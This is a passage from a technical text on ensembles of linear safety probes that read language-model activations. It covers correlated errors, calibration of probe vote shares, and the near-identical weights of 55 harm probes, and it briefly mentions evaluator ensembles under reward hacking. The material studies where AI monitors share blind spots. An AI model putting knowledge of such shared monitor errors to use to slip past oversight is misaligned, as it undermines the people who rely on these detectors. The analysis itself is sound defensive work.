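| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Ten probes whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.4 uncorrelated probes (10/7.3). If each probe's error has a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard deviation of their average error is 0.085, compared with 0.032 for ten uncorrelated probes. When the correlation differs between pairs, the formula still holds with the mean correlation as r, as long as every probe has the same error variance.

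The ten difference-of-means probes from cross-validation have a pairwise correlation of 8/9, so their effective number is 1.11. We can check this by averaging their weights, which gives exactly the probe that training once on all ten folds would produce. Each member trains on nine folds, so the averaged probe uses 10/9, or 1.11, times as much data as any one member.

A similar formula applies to classification errors. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, cite a result by Tumer and Ghosh that averaging K classifiers multiplies the added error by (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, the reciprocal of the effective number. The added error is the error rate above the lowest rate possible for the task. Kuncheva and Whitaker point out that the proof assumes the probabilities of different classes are independent, which can't be true because they add up to 1. It is unclear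 how much this affects the result.

Both formulas leave out the bias b. The mean squared error of the averaged score is b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/K), and the b² term doesn't depend on K. If synthetic training texts make every member score real conversations 0.10 too low, the average of a thousand members is also 0.10 too low. Recalibration can remove an offset that is the same for all inputs, but not one that affects a single topic, because the recalibration map receives only the score, not the text.

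Whether a shared error counts as bias or variance depends on which inputs you measure it over. Suppose every member scores security questions 0.30 too high, and these make up 5% of traffic. Over all traffic, this adds only 0.015 to the bias, and the rest of the effect is part of c. On security questions alone, it is a bias of 0.30. Averaging the members' scores doesn't reduce the error in either case. A shared error also cancels out of the difference between two members' scores, so it produces none of the disagreement that offsets overconfidence in a linear pool.

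### Measuring common failure

The true probability of harm is rarely known, so developers usually compare the members' decisions with labels instead. For two probes and a labelled test set, let A be the number of inputs that both get right, B the number that only the first gets right, C the number that only the second gets right, and D the number that both get wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker define three measures from these counts:

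- Error correlation: (AD − BC) / √((A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)). It is 1 if the probes make exactly the same mistakes and 0 if their mistakes are independent.
- Disagreement rate: (B + C) / (A + B + C + D).
- Double-fault rate: D / (A + B + C + D), the share of inputs that both get wrong.

The table compares three pairs of probes on 1,000 inputs. The two probes in a pair are equally accurate.

| Accuracy of each probe | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Error correlation | Disagreement rate | Double-fault rate |
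|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 920 | 40 | 40 | 0.65 | 4% | 4% |
| 94% | 884 | 112 | 4 | 0.01 | 11.2% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 640 | 320 | 40 | 0 | 32% | 4% |

The first two pairs have the same mean accuracy, but the probes in the first pair fail together ten times as often. The first and last pairs have the same double-fault rate, but the 94% probes in the first pair share most of their mistakes, while the 80% probes in the last pair make so many that 40 coincide by chance.

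When there are only two classes and two probes disagree, exactly one of them is right. The double-fault rate therefore equals the mean error rate minus half the disagreement rate, which is 6% − 2% = 4% for the first pair. Seldin points out in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2026) that developers can use unlabelled data to estimate the disagreement rate, as they can for a linear pool's calibration gap. The labelled examples used to measure the error rates must resemble the unlabelled ones.

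If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct decision as 0, the variance formula also gives the variance of the share of members that are wrong on an input. Kuncheva and Whitaker work through an example with seven classifiers that are each 60% accurate. The variance is 0.034 if their mistakes are independent and seven times as large, 0.240, if they make identical mistakes. It can fall to 0.004 if the classifiers tend to err on different inputs.

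These variances don't determine how often a majority vote is wrong, but the limit from counting mistakes still applies. A vote is wrong at most twice as often as its average member, so if ten members are each 94% accurate, the vote is wrong on at most 12% of inputs.

Seldin also restates the earlier disagreement-based limit using double faults. A vote's error rate is at most four times the mean double-fault rate, which again includes each member paired with itself. Suppose ten members are each 94% accurate and every two of them overlap like the second pair in the table. The mean double-fault rate is then 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 6% = 0.96%, so the vote errs on at most 3.8% of inputs, compared with 6% for a single member. If every two overlap like the first pair, the limit is 16.8%, which is weaker than the 12% limit from counting mistakes.

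A shared cause of failure also limits how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose every member misclassifies the same 5% of inputs, and each independently misclassifies 5% of the rest. A single probe is then wrong on 9.75% of inputs, a vote of three on 5.7% and a vote of nine on 5.0%. Adding more members can't bring the error below 5%.

### Why diversity predicts accuracy poorly

An ensemble's diversity is the extent to which its members make different mistakes. Kuncheva and Whitaker found that choosing members by their diversity is unreliable. They tested how well ten measures of diversity, including the three above, predicted a majority vote's gain in accuracy.

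In simulated ensembles where all members were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally dependent, every diversity measure had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the ensemble's gain over its best member. Kuncheva and Whitaker then listed all 563 ways three classifiers can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 inputs, with no restriction on how much each pair overlapped. The rank correlation between diversity and the vote's accuracy fell to about 0.52 for most measures.

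One of those 563 ensembles shows why. Its mean error correlation is −0.06, so it looks slightly more diverse than three independent classifiers, whose vote would be right 65% of the time. Its vote is right on only 17 of the 30 inputs, or 57%, which is worse than any member. The first two classifiers have an error correlation of 0.44 and are both wrong on eight inputs. The third is right on all eight but is outvoted. Its correlations with the other two are −0.39 and −0.25, which pull the mean below zero and hide the overlap between them. The three probes that each missed two of six harmful inputs failed in a similar way, because every input that one of them missed happened to be missed by another as well.

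The relationship was weaker still on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 ensembles by dividing ten measurements of breast tumours among three classifiers in every possible way for two choices of group sizes. All the classifiers trained on the same patients. The correlation between diversity and the vote's gain over the best single classifier was between 0.17 and 0.38 in absolute value, depending on how diversity was measured. The gains were small and therefore hard to predict, but a developer should also expect small gains from probes that are already accurate.

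In a related study with ensembles of three, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only two of ten measures correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of a majority vote: the double-fault rate and the variance in the share of members that are wrong. Both also depend on how accurate the members are, so neither measures diversity alone. Calculating them requires labels, and a developer who has those labels can use them to test the vote directly.

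### Hard inputs correlate the errors of any two detectors

A high error correlation doesn't prove that shared training data caused it. Suppose 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard, and two detectors trained on separate data each misclassify 1% of the easy inputs and half of the hard ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent within each group. Over all inputs, each detector is wrong on 10.8% and both are wrong on 5.0%, compared with 1.2% if their errors were independent overall. Their error correlation is 0.40, which comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard inputs.

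Difficulty can account for most of a measured correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that conditioning on difficulty cut the mean correlation from 0.585 to 0.171 across fifteen pairs of safeguards around one language model.

Ambiguous inputs have an even stronger effect if the error is defined as the score minus the label. Suppose a text has a true probability of harm of 0.5, and every member correctly scores it 0.5. Each member's error is then −0.5 if the label is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0, so the errors match exactly even though no member is defective. Correlations based on labels or outcomes therefore tend to overstate how many defects the members share.

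The ensemble's error is the same whether difficult requests or shared training data cause the correlation, but training the probes on separate data can only remove errors that come from the shared data. To tell the causes apart, a developer can train an outside probe of the same design on an equally large set of examples from another source, labelled by someone else. If its errors correlate with the members' errors about as strongly as the members' errors correlate with each other, the shared examples and labels probably add little. If the members' errors correlate much more strongly with each other, separate data may help. All these probes read the same language model's activations, so the test can't detect errors that come from those activations.

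### Correlated forecasts of COVID-19

Infectious disease forecasting provides measurements from an ensemble whose members have much in common. During the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups sent forecasts to a hub coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the hub combined them. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) examined forecasts of weekly cases from July 2020 to December 2022. They subtracted the observed number of cases from each forecast to get its error, then correlated the errors between models.

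The mean correlation was about 0.60. When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into clusters, the mean correlation within clusters was 0.82 with three clusters and 0.91 with four. Many pairs of models had correlations above 0.95. They conclude that the ensemble consisted of a few families of models rather than dozens of independent ones. They attribute this to most groups using the same data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, choosing from a small set of methods, and tuning each model for its own accuracy rather than for what it would add to the ensemble.

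The ensemble combined 28 models between April 2020 and November 2021 and was only slightly better than the best of them. Its average error was 66% of the error of a baseline that repeats the latest observation, compared with 67% for the best model and 87% for the median model.

The variance formula comes close to these figures. With 28 members and a correlation of 0.60, the effective number is 1.6, and the typical error of the average should be √(0.60 + 0.40/28) = 0.78 times that of one member. The observed ratio of the ensemble to the median model is 0.66/0.87 = 0.76. Part of the agreement may be luck, because the accuracy figures come from an evaluation of death forecasts and the correlations from case forecasts. The formula also assumes unbiased and equally good members. If the errors were uncorrelated, the ratio would be 1/√28 = 0.19. Dudley and Eisenberg's illustration shows a much larger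 gain because it divides the error by 28, but only the variance falls that fast.

Difficulty explains part of the correlation here too, since a sudden wave of infections makes every forecast too low. It doesn't easily explain the clusters, because a surprise that affects all models should raise all correlations, but those between clusters were much weaker, and some were negative. But the clusters are weaker evidence than they look, because Dudley and Eisenberg formed them from the same correlations they then averaged, which guarantees a higher mean within clusters. Some pairs of models also overlapped in different periods, so their correlations aren't fully comparable.

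### When separate training data are worth the cost

Giving each ensemble member its own part of the training data can make members more independent, but it can do more harm than good when labels are scarce. Wu and Wei's larger probe design on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needs about 920 labels to detect harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.90, and reaches 0.80 with 96 labels. Splitting 920 labels among ten members would leave each with 92, which would lower each member's AUROC from 0.90 to roughly 0.80 and so about double its shortfall from a perfect ranking.

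The harm from splitting depends on the task. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the same doubling occurs when the labels fall from 3,000 to 870, so even four members would be too many. For content-policy violations, cutting the labels from 220,000 to 11,000 raises the shortfall only from 0.10 to 0.15.

Averaging can recover some of the loss. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.80 then means the class averages are 1.19 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.90 means they are 1.81 apart. Averaging ten members keeps the distance between the class averages and multiplies the variance within each class by r + (1 − r)/10, where r is now the correlation between two members' scores within a class. To match the single probe trained on all 920 labels, this factor must be at most (1.19/1.81)² = 0.43, so r can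 be at most 0.37. The correlation between probes with the same target may well be higher, because a harmless text that resembles a harmful one tends to raise all their scores.

Splitting the training data among difference-of-means probes can't improve the ranking if the parts are equally large and have the same share of harmful examples, because averaging the members' logits then gives the same weights as training one probe on all the data. More generally, the average logit of linear probes on the same activations is also the logit of a linear probe, so the ensemble can have better weights than its members but can't detect any pattern that a single linear probe couldn't.

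Pooling members trained on the same data can still help if they differ in other ways. Averaging made Wu and Gales's image classifiers more accurate, even though the networks in each ensemble had the same design and training images. Those networks start from random weights and can end up with different solutions. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one best solution, so changing a linear probe's seed on fixed data should produce nearly the same probe. Pooling helps more when the probes read different layers or have different designs.

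*Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which uses probes to detect unsafe behaviour by AI agents, includes an ensemble that averages several fitted probes into one score. The ensemble needs no activations beyond those already extracted for the single probe, so trying it takes little extra compute.

A developer can also reduce what members share without splitting the training texts. One way is to have a second labeller mark the same texts for half the members. Another is to give each category probe its own safe examples, which may take little extra work because harmless text is usually much easier to collect than harmful text.

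For a given ensemble, a direct comparison can settle the question. With the total number of labels fixed, the developer builds three detectors:

- one probe trained on all the examples
- an ensemble whose members all train on all the examples
- an ensemble of the same size and design whose members train on separate parts

The developer combines the members of both ensembles by the same rule, recalibrates the outputs of the two ensembles and the single probe on the same held-out data, and compares their Brier scores and their recall at a fixed false positive rate. Repeating the comparison with several random splits shows whether a difference is due to one lucky split. If the ensemble trained on separate parts does best, the benefit of independence outweighs the loss from training each member on less data. If the ensemble trained on all the examples does no better than the single probe, its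 members are probably too similar for pooling to help. At least part of the test set should come from a different source and a different labeller, because otherwise the test can count the same mistakes as correct for all three detectors.

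## When agreement among probes can be read as confidence

The share of probes that flag an input can be read as the probability that the input is harmful only if that share is calibrated. For ten probes with the same target, this means that 90% of the inputs flagged by nine probes are harmful, 50% of those flagged by five are harmful, and so on. Calibrating each probe's scores doesn't guarantee this, because a probe's vote depends only on whether its score is above the threshold.

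Suppose two ensembles, each with ten probes, classify 1,000 inputs, half of them harmful. Every probe has an accuracy and an F1 of 0.92.

| Probes that flag the input | Ensemble A: inputs | Ensemble A: harmful | Ensemble B: inputs | Ensemble B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 356 | 356 (100%) | 450 | 431 (96%) |
| 9 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 5 | 88 | 44 (50%) | 0 | |
| 1 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
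| 0 | 356 | 0 (0%) | 450 | 19 (4%) |

When nine probes flag an input, it has a 90% chance of being harmful in ensemble A but only 60% in ensemble B. Both ensembles have the same mean accuracy and mean F1, but two probes from ensemble A disagree on an average of 8.9% of inputs, compared with 2% for two probes from ensemble B.

### The disagreement test

Take all the inputs with vote share v, and suppose that a fraction v of them is harmful, as calibration requires. On the harmful inputs, the members that don't flag are wrong, which is a share of 1 − v. On the harmless ones, the members that flag are wrong, which is a share of v. The mean error rate on these inputs is therefore:

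v(1 − v) + (1 − v)v = 2v(1 − v)

If we draw two members at random for one of these inputs, allowing the same member to come up twice, the chance that one flags the input and the other doesn't is also 2v(1 − v). This is true at every vote share, so if the vote share is calibrated, the mean error over all inputs equals the disagreement rate with replacement. In effect, the true label then behaves like the vote of one more randomly drawn member.

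Developers usually measure disagreement between distinct members. With K members, the two draws pick the same member 1/K of the time, and a member never disagrees with itself. The average disagreement between distinct members should therefore be K/(K − 1) times the mean error. For ten probes with a mean error of 8%, that is 8% × 10/9 = 8.9%, the rate in ensemble A.

If the two rates differ, the difference is exactly the vote share's signed calibration gap, which is positive for overconfidence. For an input with label y and vote share v, the share of members that are wrong is v + y − 2vy. Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and subtracting 2v(1 − v) gives:

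2v² − 2vy + y − v = (v − y)² − v(1 − v)

The right-hand side is the input's contribution to the gap. Averaging over all inputs gives:

gap of the vote share = mean error − disagreement with replacement

This is Rahaman and Thiery's formula for a linear pool, applied to members that score only 0 or 1. For ensemble B, the gap is 0.08 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.062, so its vote share is overconfident. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because with 1,000 inputs the standard error for a calibrated ensemble like A is only about 0.003.

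The same calculation separates the three ways in which three probes could each miss two of ten inputs:

| Misses | Disagreement between distinct probes | Disagreement with replacement | Gap of the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two probes miss the same input | 40% | 26.7% | −0.07 |
| All three miss the same inputs | 0% | 0% | +0.20 |
| Each missed input is missed by two probes | 20% | 13.3% | +0.07 |

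Mean accuracy is 0.80 in every row, so it provides information about calibration only alongside the disagreement rate, and both figures must come from the same inputs and thresholds. For a typical summary of ten probes with a mean accuracy of 0.94, the disagreement rate to look for is near 6.7%. Mean F1 can't replace mean accuracy here, because the formula uses the share of decisions that are wrong, which F1 doesn't give.

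### Independent votes are underconfident

A vote share can be miscalibrated even when the probes make independent mistakes. If ten probes each independently misclassify 8% of harmful inputs and 8% of harmless ones, any two disagree on 14.7% of inputs and the gap is −0.05. On a balanced test set, 99% of the inputs that exactly six of the ten probes flag are harmful, although the vote share is only 0.6.

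For equally accurate probes with error rate e and error correlation r, the disagreement rate between two probes is 2e(1 − e)(1 − r). Setting this equal to eK/(K − 1) gives the correlation at which the gap is zero. With an error rate of 8%, the results are:

| Members | Disagreement rate for a gap of zero | Error correlation for a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | −0.09 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.32 |
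| 10 | 8.9% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 8.1% | 0.45 |

The vote share of two probes can be calibrated only if they are never wrong together, because when they agree the share is 0 or 1, which implies certainty. Ten probes need a moderate overlap in their mistakes for the share to be calibrated. If their errors are less correlated than that, the vote share is underconfident. Shared training data can make the errors too correlated, and the vote share is then overconfident.

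### Networks trained on the same data

In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal noticed that two image classifiers trained on separate data disagree about as often as either is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found nearly the same in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) for networks trained on identical data with different random seeds. This was surprising because such networks might have made almost identical predictions. If each network has an error rate of ε, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2ε.

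They proved that if the vote share over all possible training runs is calibrated, the expected disagreement between two runs equals the expected error of one. For two classes, their argument is the 2v(1 − v) calculation above. The theorem holds for any classifier, any source of randomness in training and any test data on which the vote share is calibrated. It omits the factor K/(K − 1) because that factor applies to a fixed set of members, whereas the runs here are independent draws from an unlimited supply.

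Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks in each of four ways on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. The calibration error in this experiment sums the gaps for all ten classes, so it is larger than an ordinary ECE.

| What differs between the networks | Mean error | Disagreement rate | Calibration error, 100 networks | Calibration error, 2 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.04 | 0.42 |
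| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Networks with separate data disagreed slightly more often than they erred, so their vote shares were a little underconfident. Sharing the data lowered the disagreement rate to about 10% below the error rate, which made the vote shares mildly overconfident. The last column is consistent with what small ensembles should produce, since two networks that are each wrong a third of the time will often be wrong together.

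This result probably doesn't apply to L2-penalized linear probes that differ only in their random seed, since they make nearly identical decisions. If ten such probes have an error rate of 8%, the calibration gap of their vote share is close to 0.08.

The equality can also fail when the test data change. Jiang and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, trained them further on one of four styles of image, and tested them on all four.

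| Training images | Test images | Mean error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Photos | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Photos | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photos | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

A developer who estimated the error of photo-trained networks on unlabelled cartoons from their disagreement rate would have got 21%, when the true error was 67%. The estimate also failed on sketches but was almost exactly right on paintings. The disagreement rates were similar in all three cases, so the developer could not have used them to tell which estimates were wrong.

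### Kirsch and Gal's objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the disagreement rate is the error that the ensemble predicts for itself. An ensemble with vote share v predicts that a randomly drawn member will be wrong with probability 2v(1 − v), whatever the true labels are. The theorem then means that a calibrated ensemble predicts its own error correctly on average. They showed that the theorem holds for any classifier that outputs probabilities, whether or not it is an ensemble.

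Their practical objection is that calibration tends to be worse when networks disagree more and when the test data includes images from a new source. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. They measured calibration first on the inputs with the least disagreement, then gradually included those with more. All three measures of calibration error increased as disagreement rose, on both test sets, and were higher overall on CINIC-10. The same pattern appeared with other networks on ImageNet, and with networks fine-tuned on photos and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches.

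The argument for estimating error from disagreement is circular. It assumes that the vote share is calibrated on the new data, but checking this requires labels for that data, and a developer who had them could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper. They suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the test data resemble the training data, but they don't explain when it should hold.

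Kirsch and Gal also found that, as they included inputs with more disagreement, the test error rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate and the difference between the two levelled off. Calibration error kept growing, so it doesn't explain this regularity. Disagreement may therefore be a better guide to error than the theorem implies, though this isn't guaranteed.

The objection shows that rare disagreement among probes on new traffic doesn't prove they are accurate there. It doesn't affect the test on a labelled set, where the developer measures both rates and the gap is defined as the difference between them.

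### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A large benchmark confirms that agreement is useful on many datasets and misleading on some. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a method based on agreement between models could rank them by accuracy on 29 datasets that differ from the training data. The rank correlation with true accuracy was above 0.7 on 20 of them, but on only one of the five datasets with two classes. That dataset was CivilComments (0.82), a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. This is encouraging because CivilComments is the closest of the five to a safety probe's task. On two medical datasets the correlation was negative (−0.64 and −0.53), so the method tended to rank the less accurate models higher.

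Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence on particular subgroups causes some failures. In one face dataset, most blond people in the training data are women, and models learn to confidently classify blond men as not blond. Models that have all learned this shortcut agree on the wrong answer. The benchmark measures only rankings, so even a correlation of 1 would not show that disagreement equals error.

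The closest test to safety probes is in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The researchers fitted linear probes to 15 language models to judge whether claims are true, then compared pairs of probes on different models. On three datasets, 5% to 22% of the claims that both probes in a typical pair accepted were false. Reading their two-out-of-two vote as confidence would imply that none were. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%.

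The two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate probe got wrong, and they made the same mistake on the rest. Fitting them on separate halves of the training data lowered the error correlation by only 0.04 for logistic probes and not at all for difference-of-means probes, and it didn't change how often both accepted a false claim. Since each probe in a pair reads a different language model, ensembles on a single model could well share even more mistakes.

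Gorbett and colleagues also worked out how much shared error a developer can prove without labels. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both probes accept both claims, they must share a mistake. This method proved that at least 0.5% to 5% of the claims both probes accepted were false, while the true share was 5% to 22%. It can't detect a mistake when both probes accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as agreement on the truth. The method would also be hard to apply to safety probes, since a harmful request has no obvious opposite.

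*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores of several automated judges can't reveal an error that all the judges share. The proof adds an amount to the true quality of each response and subtracts the same amount from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Similarly, if ten probes all score security questions 0.3 too high, their outputs match what ten accurate probes would produce if those questions were more dangerous. Only outside evidence, such as human labels, can distinguish the two cases.

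*FORUM* (2026), a study of models that locate the object a sentence describes in an image, measured how often answers were correct, grouped by how many models agreed. An answer was right 31% of the time when one of three models gave it, 60% when two did and 85% when all three did. If vote share were calibrated, these figures would be 33%, 67% and 100%. Agreement was therefore a good signal of correctness, but unanimous answers were right less often than their 100% vote share suggests.

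Developers may also want to use disagreement to choose inputs for human review. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated this with ensembles of 3 to 50 members and enough reviewers to check 10% of the inputs. Reviewing the inputs whose scores disagreed most caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the ensemble's errors than reviewing those whose average score was most uncertain (with two classes, those closest to 0.5). If ten probes all score an input 0.5, they agree perfectly, but the ensemble's decision is no better than a coin toss. The simulation used no trained detectors and its members shared only one simple source of error, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real probes.

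### What a gap of zero leaves open

A calibrated vote share always passes the disagreement test, but a miscalibrated one can pass too, because overconfidence at some vote shares can cancel underconfidence at others. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which half the inputs have a vote share of 0.1 and half have 0.2. Error and disagreement are equal if the true frequencies in the two halves are 0.1 and 0.2, but also if they are 0.25 and 0.

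A change in the base rate can cause this kind of cancellation. Suppose ensemble A moves from the balanced test set to traffic in which 10% of inputs are harmful, and each class otherwise looks the same. Its probes are wrong equally often on harmful and harmless inputs, and they disagree equally often on both, so the mean error stays at 8% and the disagreement rate at 8.9%. The gap is still zero. But the odds of harm at each vote share are now nine times lower:

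| Probes that flag the input | Vote share | Share harmful at a base rate of 50% | Share harmful at a base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.2% |

The vote share is now overconfident at nine flags and underconfident at one flag, and the two effects cancel exactly. At five flags it is far too high, but errors at a share of 0.5 don't affect the gap. The ECE has risen from 0 to 0.06. A gap far from zero therefore proves that the vote share is miscalibrated, but if the gap is near zero, the developer has to check each vote share separately.

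That check is simple, because ten probes can produce only eleven vote shares. For each number of flags, the developer measures the fraction of held-out inputs that are harmful, and can then report that fraction instead of the vote share. For nine flags from ensemble B, the developer would report 60% instead of 90%. This estimate comes from 50 inputs and has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so rare vote shares need a larger held-out set.

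None of this applies to probes with different targets, because the derivation compares every probe with the same label. Suppose a fraud probe and a self-harm probe are both always right, each flags 5% of inputs, and they never flag the same one. Their mean error is zero and they disagree on 10% of inputs, so the formula would give a gap of −0.05, but this gap doesn't indicate underconfidence.

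## Fifty-five harm probes: average scores on familiar and new inputs

High mean accuracy on familiar inputs is weak evidence of how well an ensemble handles new ones. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained one linear probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm. The individual probes had a mean accuracy of 0.90 on held-out data from their training datasets, while the ensemble had a mean accuracy of 0.65 on two other datasets.

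### Ten harmful prompts per category

Shah and colleagues took activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They used the output of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. They trained a separate probe for every subcategory at every layer, 1,760 in total. The harmful examples for each probe are the tokens of 10 prompts about its subcategory, such as employment scams or data theft. The safe examples are the tokens of 10 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. They used 80% of each probe's data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

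Shah and colleagues do not state whether all the probes used the same 10 Alpaca prompts, or whether the data were split by prompt or by token. Both details affect what the 0.90 means. On the first, their overview mentions only "a set of safe prompts". On the second, a split by token can put tokens from the same prompt in both the training set and the test set. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so a probe could score well by recognising a prompt from training. If the data were split by prompt, each test set would contain only about two prompts, and results should vary widely between categories. Outside layer 2, every AUROC was at least 0.94, so a split by token seems more likely.

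Class imbalance may also inflate the probes' accuracy. On a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, one group of probes all had accuracies above 0.84 but AUROCs as low as 0.35. On a balanced test set, an accuracy of 0.84 guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.68. If both figures come from the same test set, at least three quarters of its tokens must belong to one class, which could easily happen if the safe and harmful prompts differ in length. A probe that always chose the larger class would then have an accuracy of 0.75 or more. The mean AUROC of 0.97 on Llama is better evidence than accuracy that the probes separate the two kinds of token.

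### From 0.90 to 0.65

The 0.90 is an average over probes, each tested on its own subcategory. For the second figure, Shah and colleagues used the maximum of the 55 probe scores at each layer to classify 100 harmful prompts from the safety benchmark HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They plot accuracy by layer for each dataset but don't define the mean, which is probably the average over all layers and both datasets. If so, a detector that flagged nothing would get 0.50, and if accuracy averaged 0.90 on GSM8K, it would average only 0.40 on HarmBench.

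The two averages differ in both the detector and the inputs, and the study has no figures for the two combinations that would separate these changes:

| | Familiar inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual probes | 0.90 | no figure |
| Ensemble (maximum score) | no figure | 0.65 |

With one shared threshold, taking the probes' maximum score can add false alarms but can't miss a harmful prompt that any probe catches. Accuracy on the harmless GSM8K prompts stayed high at most layers, while accuracy on HarmBench was high in the middle layers and fell towards the first and last ones. Most of the errors were therefore missed harmful prompts, which suggests that the new inputs, rather than the combining rule, were the main cause of the drop. On Qwen2, the ensemble missed even more of the HarmBench prompts.

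The unit of measurement may have changed too. The probes learned to classify tokens, and Shah and colleagues do not explain how they turned token scores into a decision about a whole prompt.

Accuracy on familiar inputs was also a poor guide to how performance on new inputs would change. When the researchers trained probes on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, mean accuracy on familiar inputs fell by only 0.01, to 0.89. The ensemble's accuracy on new inputs fell by 0.05, to 0.60.

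### Why the ensemble raised few false alarms

If 55 probes each flagged 5% of safe inputs independently, their maximum score would flag 94% of those inputs (1 − 0.95^55), and accuracy on GSM8K would be 6%. Shah and colleagues observed high accuracy instead, which the probes' weights may explain.

The researchers used effective rank to measure how similar the probes' weight vectors are. Effective rank is the smallest number of directions that captures a chosen share of the vectors' total squared length. At a share of 95%, it was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors are equally long and every pair forms the same angle, then any two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, or an angle below 19 degrees, so the probes are nearly identical.

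Similar words also trigger different probes. Shah and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring words for several probes on text from another dataset. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 share nine of the ten, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

If two probes have the same weights and differ only in the constant b, one flags everything the other flags and possibly more. An ensemble that takes the maximum score of 55 such probes therefore flags exactly what the most sensitive probe flags, so if that probe has a false positive rate of 5%, the ensemble does too.

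GSM8K may also be an easy test of false alarms, because mathematics problems rarely resemble harmful requests. If each of the 55 probes flagged 0.09% of the problems, together they would flag only 5%, even if their errors were independent. Other harmless text is harder to classify. In examples picked out by Shah and colleagues, a probe gave a score of 0.92 to the word "weapon" in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives and 0.85 to "threat" in a weather report. Measuring each probe's false positive rate on GSM8K, and counting how many probes flag each wrongly flagged problem, would show how much each explanation contributes.

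### A direction for harm or for the dataset

Near-identical weights could mean that the model represents many kinds of harm along one common direction. They could also come from the training data. Split the difference between the average activation of a harmful category k and that of the safe prompts into three parts:

difference = h + f + dₖ

Here h comes from harmfulness itself, f from all other differences between the harmful dataset and Alpaca, such as phrasing and length, and dₖ from the topic of category k. A difference-of-means probe uses the sum h + f + dₖ as its weights, and logistic regression responds to the same differences. If h + f is much larger than dₖ, the 55 weight vectors are nearly parallel, regardless of whether h or f makes h + f large.

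Using the same 10 safe prompts for every probe would make the probes somewhat more similar. This is unlikely to be enough by itself, because it gives the sampling errors of difference-of-means probes a correlation of only 0.5. But f would remain even if each probe had its own 10 prompts, as long as they all came from Alpaca.

Starting weights are a third possible cause. Plain gradient descent changes a linear probe's weights only along directions that occur in its training activations. Twenty short prompts contain perhaps a few hundred tokens, and each probe has 4,096 weights, so much of the random starting pattern could remain after training. If every probe began with the same random weights, they would all keep that pattern.

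Shah and colleagues also clustered the weight vectors and compared the clusters with the broader harm categories in the dataset. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groupings. The index averaged 0.0003 over the layers and never exceeded 0.072, so the clustering did not group probes for related harms together. The model may still have separate representations of fraud and violence, because ten prompts may be too few to estimate dₖ, and clustering by distance can group nearly parallel vectors by length.

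Although the probes' weights are nearly identical, other directions are informative too. When the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained, mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. This fits the dataset explanation, because two datasets can differ in many ways at once, but harm could also be represented along several directions.

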